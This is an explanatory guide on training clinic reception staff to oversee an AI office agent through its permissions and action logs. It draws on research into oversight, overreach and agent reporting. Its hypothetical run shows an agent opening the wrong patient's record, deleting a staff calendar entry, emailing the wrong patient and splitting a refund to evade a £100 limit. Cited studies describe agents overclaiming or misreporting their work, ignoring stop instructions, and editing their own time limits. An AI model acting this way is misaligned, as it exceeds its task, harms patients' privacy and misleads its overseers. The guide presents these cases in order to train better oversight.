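# Training non-expert staff to oversee AI agents through their permissions and action logs

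## Why an agent's actions need watching as well as its output

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. A chatbot answers questions with text, but an agent can also send an email, change a record or pay a bill, and it usually chooses these steps and their order without further instruction. Organisations have begun to use agents for ordinary office work, often supervised by frontline staff such as receptionists, clerks and caseworkers, who have no training in machine learning or software. An overseer is the person whose job is to notice and correct what an agent does wrong. Training people for that job is harder than it looks, because much of the harm an agent can do does not show in the answer it delivers.

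People without software backgrounds are already a sizeable minority of those who run agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put knowledge workers at about 20% of the 5 million weekly users of its Codex agent in June, and reported that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). However, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of American workers do not regularly use AI of any kind. OpenAI's figures also count people who chose to run an agent, unlike receptionists whose employer has told them to watch one.

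### How an agent works

A run, or one job from start to finish, begins with a goal in ordinary language, such as "deal with the new message from this patient". A language model turns the goal into a plan. The model produces only text, so it cannot change a calendar or a bank account directly. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to another program that names an operation and its details, such as "move appointment 4417 to Thursday at 10:20". Surrounding software checks the request against any limits that apply, passes it to the calendar program and returns the result to the model. The model uses the result to decide on its next tool call, and may drop the original plan. The run ends when the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another request.

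*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as three parts: the model, the surrounding software (which engineers call the harness) and the environment where its actions take effect. This division matters to an overseer because the harness sets the limits on what the agent can do. It can prevent a very capable model from acting at all or give a weak one access to the accounts.

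A permission, which is easy to confuse with an instruction, determines what an agent is technically able to do, with which data and in which systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent had access to the researcher's real inbox, began deleting messages, and did not stop when told to. The instruction influenced what the model was likely to attempt, but only a permission would have determined what the software carried out.

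Software can apply a permission through an approval prompt or a standing rule. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. A standing rule is a decision made in advance about a whole kind of action, and in Yan's version it can be "allow", "ask" or "never". "Allow" and "never" require no further decision, but "ask" sends each case to a person as an approval prompt. A set of rules that mostly reads "ask" therefore leaves most decisions to be made case by case.

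None of these settings captures what the user wanted done on a particular day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concluded that a permission system should treat what the agent can do and what the user asked for separately. Overreach is an action the agent was able to take but the assigned task did not call for.

### A clinic's office agent

A hypothetical clinic has an office agent that reads the shared mailbox and the billing records, changes the calendar, emails patients and issues refunds of up to £100. The reception staff oversee it while also answering the phone and staffing the front desk. The agent completes 120 runs a day of about 10 actions each, or about 1,200 actions. At 15 seconds each, reading them all would take five hours.

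In one of those runs, patient A has written to ask for a Thursday appointment and to complain of paying the same bill twice. The surrounding software notes down every tool call and what came back:

| Call | Request | Result from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read new message from patient A | Message text |
| 2 | Open billing record of patient A | Two charges of £140 on the same day |
| 3 | Open billing record of patient B (same surname) | Full record |
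| 4 | Read calendar for Thursday | One entry at 10:20: "Hold, nurse training" |
| 5 | Delete the 10:20 entry | Success |
| 6 | Move patient A's appointment to Thursday 10:20 | Success |
| 7 | Refund £140 to patient A | Refusal: above £100 limit |
| 8 | Refund £100 to patient A | Success |
| 9 | Refund £40 to patient A | Success |
| 10 | Email confirmation to patients A and B | Accepted for sending |

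The closing message reads: "Appointment moved to Thursday at 10:20. Duplicate charge of £140 refunded. Patient informed by email."

Everything in that message is true, and patient A got what they asked for. A receptionist who checks the appointment and the refund total will find both correct. But the agent also opened the billing record of a stranger with the same surname, deleted a nurse's training slot, and told patient B about patient A's appointment and refund. When it hit the £100 limit, which presumably exists so that a person reviews larger sums, the agent avoided it by making two smaller payments.

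The first three faults are overreach, because the clinic had given the agent access to billing records, the calendar and email, and the agent used more of that access than the task needed. The task did require the £140 refund, but the software blocked that sum as a single payment, and the agent made it as two payments, which the software allowed. An overseer who checks only whether each action was allowed will approve all four.

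Real runs probably seldom go wrong in so many ways at once, but the kinds of fault are familiar. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists agents that silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information, make private data public and make unauthorised payments. It is a position paper, so it shows that these faults happen but not how often. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) describes an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that tried to work around a restriction by editing its own code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran over.

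A clinic can judge an agent mainly by its results, as it would a contractor, when the agent can't change anything. If the agent could only draft replies for a receptionist to read and send, there would be little to check beyond the draft and what the agent had read to write it. The objection that an agent is only worth having if nobody needs to retrace its steps fails once the agent can change things, because its closing message describes the requested result and the damage may be elsewhere, such as in patient B's inbox or the nurse's diary. A correct result is also weaker evidence of sound work than it seems. Passi and Singh describe an agent whose figures for a group of fruit flies passed a laboratory's checks although it had measured only one fly, which happened to be close to the average.

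### Who wrote the record

The table above is an action log, a record of the agent's tool calls written by the surrounding software. The closing message is text from the same model that chose the actions. Many products also show the user a trace, an account of steps and reasons that can mix lines copied from the log with lines the agent composed. It is useful for an overseer to know whether software recorded a given line on the screen or the model wrote it.

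*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' plans, action logs and final reports across 5,851 sessions with developers. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A second model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even when reconstruction meant just estimating the number of reads, edits and commands.

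Reports omit actions partly because sessions are long. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report four claims, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Shorter runs leave less to omit, and the clinic's three short sentences cover four of ten actions. Thin reports were normal, though, and reports from sessions in which the developer later had to change the agent's work were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others. An overseer can therefore learn little about whether the work needs changing from how complete the closing message is.

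The same study found that when an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow what it had done, but the further it strayed, the more the report resembled the abandoned plan. A match between plan and report is therefore little evidence of what the agent did in between. A receptionist who reads a sensible plan and a matching report may still take them for independent evidence, though the same model wrote both.

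An agent's report can be false as well as short. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then used the recorded tool calls to check which files the agents had opened. Reading even one line of a file counted as opening it. Each model could take in all the files it was given at once, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it gave a misleading account: it explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% and failed to mention the gap in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

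Those percentages should not be applied to the clinic. An agent is more likely to skim when reviewing a large pile of files than when moving one appointment, and the models tested are or soon will be out of date. The method still applies, because Smyth and colleagues could tell a true report from a false one only by checking a record the agent had not written.

Agents doing office work can also report success when an action has failed. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of test cases for agents that go wrong without any attacker, gives two examples. In one, an email tool returns a failure but the agent tells the user the message was sent. In the other, three files upload and two fail, but the agent reports that all five uploaded. These examples are illustrations for people labelling data and don't show how often such errors happen. Users do report them, though. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which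 sorts failures that users reported, 679 cases (10.3% of the total) involve an agent misstating what it had done. The rate per run can't be calculated from these complaints, because people rarely post about runs that went well and can't report errors they didn't notice.

A reader can also infer too much from the log, which shows only that a call took place and what the tool returned. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a checking program returned the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and the agent reported "All clean." The line did not establish that the files were free of errors. Similarly, "accepted for sending" in the clinic's tenth call means only that the mail system took the message, which is not enough to support "patient informed".

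A log also does not show which entries matter. Call 5 looks like a routine deletion to anyone who does not know that the nurse's training took weeks to arrange. The receptionist may well be a better judge of this entry than an engineer.

### Where the evidence comes from

There appears to be no controlled trial of a complete training course for this job, so anyone designing one for the clinic has to draw on related fields. The most direct evidence comes from research on AI agents and their users, but most of it concerns coding agents and programmers, who can read a technical log and often test whether the work is correct. Yan's experiment is much closer to the situation of reception staff, because its 113 participants had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which were overreach. However, 18 actions is a small fraction of the clinic's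 1,200, no real patient or colleague was at risk, and the experiment compared designs for permission systems rather than ways of teaching people to use them.

Researchers have spent decades studying people who watch a machine that usually works. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop partly to aviation, and they cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The people in these studies had a similar task to the clinic's staff, but their circumstances were less similar. A pilot trains for years and watches equipment with a known set of functions, while an agent puts together a new sequence of actions for each job, and nobody can list every possible sequence beforehand. The findings about attention therefore probably apply to the clinic better than the findings about which faults to expect.

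Security research comes closest to this problem in the people it studies, who are ordinary users and office staff facing permission requests, warnings and fraudulent messages. Yan draws on this research for the points that people overlook or misunderstand permissions and that repeated notices become a heavy burden, both of which apply directly to approval prompts. The danger differs, though, because a fraudulent email comes from an outsider, and staff can learn to distrust outsiders. The clinic's agent is the employer's own tool and is usually right, so a receptionist has to learn to doubt it selectively.

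## Deciding what frontline staff are responsible for

A receptionist who doubts something the agent did needs to know what to do next, so the clinic has to define the job before it can train anyone for it. Reception staff can make some decisions themselves but need to escalate others to someone with more knowledge or authority. Software should block some actions outright, so that staff don't have to decide about them. Passi and Singh advise organisations to name in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its logins, order a rerun, inspect its records or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

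One way to divide the decisions is by what a person would need to know to make them. A limit that holds whatever the case, such as a maximum refund, can go into the software. Where the answer depends on local facts, such as which calendar entries were hard to arrange, reception staff are usually the best judges. Decisions with legal or larger financial consequences should go to a specialist, as should anything that requires knowledge of the agent's settings. For the hypothetical clinic, the result might be:

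| Area | Reception staff decide | Goes to a specialist | Software blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Whether the agent opened the right record | Any access to a wrong patient's record (data protection lead) | Records of anyone but the patient who wrote in |
| Calendar | Whether the agent may delete an entry that staff made | Disputes over clinicians' time (practice manager) | Deleting more than one entry per run |
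| Refunds | Whether a refund of up to £100 is due | Any larger refund (billing manager) | Payments to one patient that add up to more than £100 in a week |
| Email | Whether the message is right for this patient | An email that reached the wrong person (data protection lead) | Messages to more than one patient |
| The agent itself | Pausing it, at any time and without asking | Restarting it after a fault, or changing its permissions (practice manager and supplier) | Any attempt by the agent to change its own permissions |

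Under these rules the software would have prevented three of the four faults in patient A's run: opening patient B's record, splitting the refund and emailing both patients. The deletion would have needed a receptionist's approval, and one who knew about the nurse's training could have refused it. But the blocks also delay legitimate work. If a mother writes about appointments for two children with separate records, the agent can't finish the job and a receptionist has to do it by hand. Patient A would also have waited longer for the £140.

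Staff can pause the agent but not restart it, because an unnecessary pause delays some appointments, while a hasty restart may repeat the fault with other patients.

A small clinic may have no specialist beyond a practice manager and the supplier's help desk, so its contract with the supplier is important. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations insist on access to the relevant logs and a right to independent review. Otherwise they depend on the supplier's goodwill when something goes wrong.

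The division of responsibility also has to fit the time staff have. In half an hour, they can read about a tenth of the agent's daily actions, or 12 complete runs. If a job description makes them responsible for "checking the agent's work" without saying which tenth to check, nobody can do the job as written. Asking staff to approve every action would not help either, because people who get too many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

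### What training can supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that it works only if the person doing it meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it.
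- **Self-control:** they can choose that action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted person may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Any one of the conditions can fail while the others hold. When the agent is about to delete the nurse's training slot, a receptionist may have no way to stop it, not know what the entry is for, be too tired to concentrate, or just want the mailbox cleared before lunch.

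Passi and Singh's version has four components: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. An overseer has to know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, see and interpret its actions, be able to direct it (by limiting its access to data, for example), and step in soon enough to pause, redirect or undo its work. Knowledge and observation roughly amount to epistemic access, while control and intervention both need causal power. Passi and Singh do not list the overseer's state of mind or motives separately. They stress that intervention depends on the other three components, because an overseer can't use a pause button well without being able to tell when to press it. In the agents they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

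Training most directly gives staff knowledge. A course can teach receptionists how the agent works, which faults to expect and what each button does. It can only partly equip them to observe the agent, because a receptionist who has learned to read an action log still needs a product that displays one.

Control has to come from the employer and the software. Sterz and colleagues say training can help with causal power by teaching people to make fuller use of the controls they have, but the controls must exist first. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the overseer's actions make no difference. If the practice manager always restarts the agent without reading why someone paused it, the pause button is close to a pseudo-option, and training the receptionist will not change that.

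Self-control depends heavily on working conditions. People can learn to notice when their attention is slipping, but training cannot remove competing duties, such as a receptionist's phone calls. Sterz and colleagues add that time pressure limits what an overseer can find out and, in extreme cases, also removes their causal power, as when they have only a split second to override a decision.

Staff intentions matter even though most receptionists presumably want to protect patients, because a job can give people conflicting goals. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to pick the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. A receptionist whose manager measures how fast the mailbox empties has a similar conflict. Accountability can also backfire, because people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave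 its decisions alone if they doubt they could justify overriding them. A clinic that wants staff to use the pause button should probably ask for no more than a one-line note.

This analysis is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of the links they draw between working conditions and effective oversight still need considerable empirical research. They cite work suggesting that people who encounter system errors during training get better at spotting them later, but they acknowledge that the benefits of training and similar aids look inconsistent across studies. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, a working group concluded that training makes oversight possible but is not itself oversight. A clinic may therefore have nobody overseeing the agent even if every receptionist has passed the course.

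### How developers oversee agents

Developers have more experience supervising agents than most other workers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Most used agents daily, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work: control in advance, planning with the agent, live monitoring and later review. They had asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions.

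Control in advance means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. A third was given an agent set up by another team, and did not think their own team had chosen even the model. Receptionists will usually be in the third developer's position. They can still report missing limits, since they see the cases where a rule would have helped, but someone else has to change the settings.

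In joint planning, developers draft a plan with the agent, correct it, and break large tasks into pieces small enough to check. Little of this applies to the clinic's routine work, where an incoming message starts each run and nobody is present to discuss a plan. It could apply to unusual jobs, such as finding new dates for 40 appointments when a doctor falls ill. A receptionist could ask the agent for a plan first, then let it move five appointments before allowing the rest.

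Even these experienced users rarely watched an agent live. When they did, they mostly skimmed or relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. One found that redirecting a running agent did not get it back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because they had given their agents small, quick tasks. People supervising longer runs might watch more closely, but a receptionist who is also serving patients has less opportunity to watch than a developer at a desk, so the clinic shouldn't count on live monitoring as a safeguard.

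The developers discussed later review more than any other form of oversight, and it seems the most transferable, but the clinic lacks two things that make it work for software. Developers can often run automatic tests, and several treated a passing test as proof that the code was correct, but no such test exists for whether a nurse's training session matters. Developers can also review code before it goes into use, whereas the clinic's agent acts on live records, so patient B already has the email by the time a receptionist reviews the run. Later review can restore a deleted calendar entry, but after a disclosure it mostly helps the clinic identify whom to apologise to. The clinic would get closer to the developers' arrangement by holding certain emails as drafts until someone has read them.

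Some of the developers' shortcuts would be poor ones to teach. The developers often treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's comparison of plans, logs and reports gives little reason to do so. They also tended to trust the agent more when the work was unfamiliar to them, such as code in a programming language they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to struggle more than these developers, which is plausible, but they interviewed no other users. A receptionist checking a calendar may be more familiar with the task than a developer checking code in a new language.

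### Whether training shifts the blame

Some critics object that appointing and training an overseer mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, explains in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that this person protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. He gives the example of two Boeing crashes in which an automated system had kept pushing the plane's nose down, but people first blamed the pilots.

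In the clinic example, the objection is that training would shift blame onto the receptionist. The supplier designed the agent, and the managers chose its permissions and the number of runs per day. The receptionist controls none of this but has "oversight of the agent" in the job description. When patient B complains, the managers can produce a signed record showing that the receptionist had completed a course on wrong recipients. The clinic would then be asked why the receptionist missed the email, when without the course it would have had to explain why nobody was checking.

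There is good evidence that overseers often cannot prevent failures. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached their answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. There is much less evidence that frontline staff are already taking the blame for agents' failures. The Boeing case concerns older automation, and Passi and Singh's own fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows how hard the checking is but doesn't describe anyone being blamed for missing something. The objection is best read as a prediction from other industries, though a fairly credible one because it is so easy to name an overseer.

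Defenders of frontline oversight can reply that people who know the work notice things specialists miss. Passi and Singh's fieldwork supports this. A researcher they call Ryo was checking an agent's analysis of how flies walk, and began with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. Someone who knew only the software would have had no reason to look for that pattern. Langer and colleagues include a summary of a talk by Motahhare Eslami, who described ordinary users finding algorithmic harms that formal expert audits had missed. Those users were members of the public investigating online platforms, so this example supports the general point better than it supports any claim about employees.

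The fly laboratory also shows the limits of such knowledge. Ryo described an error that can arise because one programming language numbers items from zero and another from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, while the plot still looks right. A reception desk will have similar errors, such as a time-zone setting that moves some appointments by an hour. Staff may notice a strange result, but finding the cause takes someone with technical knowledge. Staff also keep their advantage only while they do enough of the ordinary work themselves to stay good at it.

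The reply is a good reason to involve receptionists, but it does not answer the objection, because noticing a fault is different from being able to prevent it. The analysis by Sterz and colleagues is more helpful. They argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. In patient A's run, the agent sent the email without asking anyone, so the receptionist had no power to stop it and should not answer for it. If the clinic had held the email as a draft, displayed both recipients clearly and allowed time to read it, the receptionist would share responsibility for approving it. A fair job description would say in advance that staff answer for the prompts they decide and the runs assigned to them for review, and that management answers for everything the agent may do without asking, and training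 is hard to defend if the clinic is unwilling to put this in writing.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duties on organisations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the example, the deployer is the clinic, not the receptionist. The Act covers deployers in the EU, and those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. The clinic charges in pounds, and if it is a British practice with only local patients, it is probably outside the Act, but an Irish or German clinic with the same agent would be covered.

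Article 4, on AI literacy, is the training duty that applies now. It originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, and lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The law firm Cooley says the change took effect on 27 July 2026. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), organisations do not have to guarantee that each individual reaches a particular level of competence. A clinic could therefore probably meet the duty with a course that leaves some receptionists unable to spot a wrong recipient.

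Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding, but they concern only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues analysed the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
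- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This comes close to what critics of the moral crumple zone ask for, since it pairs training with the power to act. The Act also lets member states adopt rules or allow collective agreements that protect workers better, and these could include limits on blaming an overseer.

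Neither article binds deployers of high-risk systems yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the Act takes full effect only in 2028. Even then, an agent that moves appointments and pays small refunds would probably not count as high-risk. An agent that decides who qualifies for a public benefit might count, so a caseworker overseeing it could gain a legal claim to authority and support that a receptionist overseeing the appointments agent lacks.

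The Act also leaves open how an organisation should show that its overseers are competent. When Laux recorded the podcast, the technical standards meant to fill in the detail were unfinished, and the International Organization for Standardization was not close to completing its own standard on human oversight. Laux worries about a checklist approach, in which an employer hands a new overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks the box for instruction. To find out whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards, which Laux concedes is slow and expensive.

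## Choosing what staff need to know about the agent

An employer that wants to give overseers more than Laux's two sheets of paper has to decide what to teach them. A course could cover machine learning (how language models learn and why they make mistakes), the particular agent (what it can access and how it tends to fail), or the job itself (such as when a refund is due or which calendar entries took weeks to arrange). A clinic's receptionists, for example, already know most of the job, and the clinic can spare them for only a few hours. The evidence is patchy, but it favours using those hours to teach them about the clinic's own agent and how to check its work, with very little machine learning.

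### How much of the mechanism to explain

Psychologists have studied a version of this question since at least 1983. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes two strong and opposite intuitions that people have about it. Knowing how a machine works seems certain to help in using it, yet such knowledge also seems useless, since almost everyone can make a phone call and very few people know how the telephone system works.

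They tested this on 40 people with a control panel of switches, buttons and lights. Everyone learned the same ten procedures for making one light flash, eight of which dealt with malfunctions. Half first studied a description and diagram of the parts inside the panel and had to pass a quiz on them. For this group, the researchers presented the panel as the weapon controls of the starship in *Star Trek*. The other half learned the procedures by rote.

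The people who studied the diagram learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the rote group. Over three later tests they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, against 67%. A week after the training the gap was smaller (79% against 71%), but the diagram group still found a shortcut about three times as often when one existed. Learning the diagram took about 19 minutes and saved only about 13 minutes of procedure training, so the reason to teach it is the better performance afterwards.

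The diagram also failed to help with one fault that called for a diagnosis. A lit indicator showed that the panel's main energy store was working, so if the weapon still did not fire, the weapon itself had to be broken and trying the spare store was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week later, only two of the 18 people who had studied the diagram handled this fault correctly, as did four of the 19 who had not. During training, everyone had practised the right response until they got it right three times in a row. Kieras and Bovair suggest that people had merged the malfunction procedures into one simple rule of always trying the other store before giving up.

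To explain why the diagram helped elsewhere, they argue that a description of a machine helps only if people can use it to work out what to do. Their description named the parts and showed how they were connected, without explaining how any part worked. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that the general principles behind a system were not important for working out what to do.

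The equivalent for the clinic is a diagram with six boxes: the model, the surrounding software, the calendar, the billing system, the mail system and the action log. A receptionist can use it to work out, for example, that pausing the agent prevents the next tool call but does not recall an email that the mail system has already accepted. Given what happened with the broken weapon, the trainer should work through conclusions like this aloud and return to the exceptions later, because people who have practised an exception can still fall back on a simpler rule.

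An agent is less predictable than a control panel, which always responds to the same switches in the same way. The diagram lets staff predict what the surrounding software will do with a request, such as refusing a £140 refund, but not what the model will request next. A lesson on how engineers train models would not let them predict that either.

### Lessons about AI in general

The main argument for teaching staff some machine learning is that no list of an agent's failures can be complete. Staff who understand why models go wrong might recognise a fault that the course never mentioned. This is plausible, but recent experiments give it little support.

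In one study, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model going through training. They scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), including on its questions about how AI works, but about the same on recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested interactive tutorials with 605 people, but focused on how well they learned concepts such as fairness and bias in language models. A receptionist could understand those concepts and still not notice that an agent had sent a message to the wrong recipient.

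A short, specific warning has done better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some saw a warning that such models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their beliefs by about 48% and did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI more broadly. The second result is encouraging for the clinic, which needs staff to doubt a useful agent selectively.

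But short lessons do not always work. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research tools for looking inside models so that non-experts can use them, cites a study that, according to its title, found that a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce people's over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations. These experiments used different tasks, and none involved overseeing an agent, so they can't show how specific a lesson has to be. They suggest, however, that a clinic should not treat a high AI-literacy quiz score as a sign that staff will catch faults.

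### Whether technical skill protects people

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether understanding the technology is enough to catch a coding agent's mistakes. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python programming, and each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a hidden fault that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions said plainly that the checks covered only basic functions.

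People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. Success rose with self-rated skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers, but even advanced programmers fixed it only 57.1% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Confidence was also a poor guide to success. In 79% of the attempts where people missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

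In these tasks Python was the work itself, so the result is better evidence that job knowledge helps than that technical knowledge in general does. For a receptionist, the equivalent is knowing the appointment book, not learning Python. By the same reasoning, months of using the clinic's agent may not make anyone better at catching its faults.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) also suggests that job knowledge helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but it found at most a modest advantage. It compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring, some of which came with a wrong suggestion from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without explaining it, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A receptionist may likewise lose the advantage of job knowledge when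 an agent explains its choice fluently.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking failed, which is probably their most useful result for course designers. Laziness explains little of the failure, because people went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 attempts. But in 23 attempts they only did something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not understand what it meant.

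In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A general check, such as rerunning the example, might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Staff don't need to understand machine learning to think of that test, and a receptionist who deals with refunds might well think of it sooner than a programmer.

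Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but more of those checks were relevant, and participants were better at interpreting what they found. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain.

A general reminder that the agent can fail seems to wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at most. If the result holds up, telling receptionists to "stay alert" will achieve little, and the course should give them particular things to compare.

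### Which failures to teach

A course can't cover everything an agent might do wrong, so the clinic has to choose what to include. *Babysitting AI Agents* provides the most detailed list of failures, drawn from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. With the help of a language model, the researchers found 6,623 failures in these posts and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups. Problems with stopping and with wasted resources made up 29.0% of the failures, and failures to follow instructions or plans made up 26.8%. Next came false accounts (17.3%), overstepping authority (15.7%), and social failings such as flattery or overconfidence (6.8%). The rarest were exposing information (2.5%) and meeting a target while missing its purpose (1.9%).

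The clinic should not simply teach the most common types of failure, because the sample is heavily skewed. Most posts came from forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts. The researchers looked for communities about administrative work but found only tiny, mostly inactive ones, so agents like the clinic's hardly appear. People also tend to post about failures that annoyed or surprised them, so the sample probably under-represents routine failures.

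The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios of five failure types and said whether they had experienced them. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these users had experienced it. The survey sample was also skewed, as 45% of respondents were software engineers and 32% worked in research. It was also small, with only 14 to 17 people rating each type.

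It is better to choose what to teach by how serious a failure is and how easily it escapes notice. The users expected the more serious types of failure to be harder to notice. They gave the highest severity ratings to getting round a security control (4.24 out of 5) and exposing information (4.14), although only one of the 14 people who rated exposure had experienced it. These are opinions about written scenarios, but the pattern makes sense for an office, where a misdirected email produces no error message and a flattering tone is obvious to everyone.

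A failure also has to be one that a receptionist can recognise and do something about. Seven types seem to meet these tests at the clinic:

| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | What it might look like at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction | 13.0% | Booking a new patient into a 10-minute slot when the clinic's instructions say 20 |
| Misreporting what it did | 10.3% | Reporting a confirmation as sent after the mail system refused it |
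| Working outside the task | 7.5% | Moving a follow-up visit that the patient never mentioned |
| Stopping too early | 4.5% | Cancelling the old appointment without booking a new one |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 4.2% | Deleting a calendar entry that staff had made |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Sending patient A a letter about patient B that someone had misfiled |
| Getting round a control | 1.3% | Splitting a refund to stay under the limit |

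How serious it is for an agent to stop too early is a judgement call. The survey respondents considered it one of the mildest failures, but most of them worked with software, where an unfinished job can usually wait until someone notices. An unfinished booking may leave a patient without an appointment they need urgently.

The most common type on Reddit, at 15.4%, was an agent that keeps running without making progress. It is not in the table because a time limit in the software can end such a run, and a receptionist would add little by watching for it.

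The clinic should eventually replace the examples with its own. To collect them, the practice manager would probably learn more by showing staff the table and asking which rows they have seen than by asking "what has gone wrong so far?" When the researchers asked their 73 users a similar question, only 36 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, users recognised every type from experience.

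### A syllabus for the clinic

The syllabus below is for receptionists who already know how the front desk works. A temporary worker would need to learn this first, because most of the useful checks depend on it.

| Staff learn | Reason |
|---|---|
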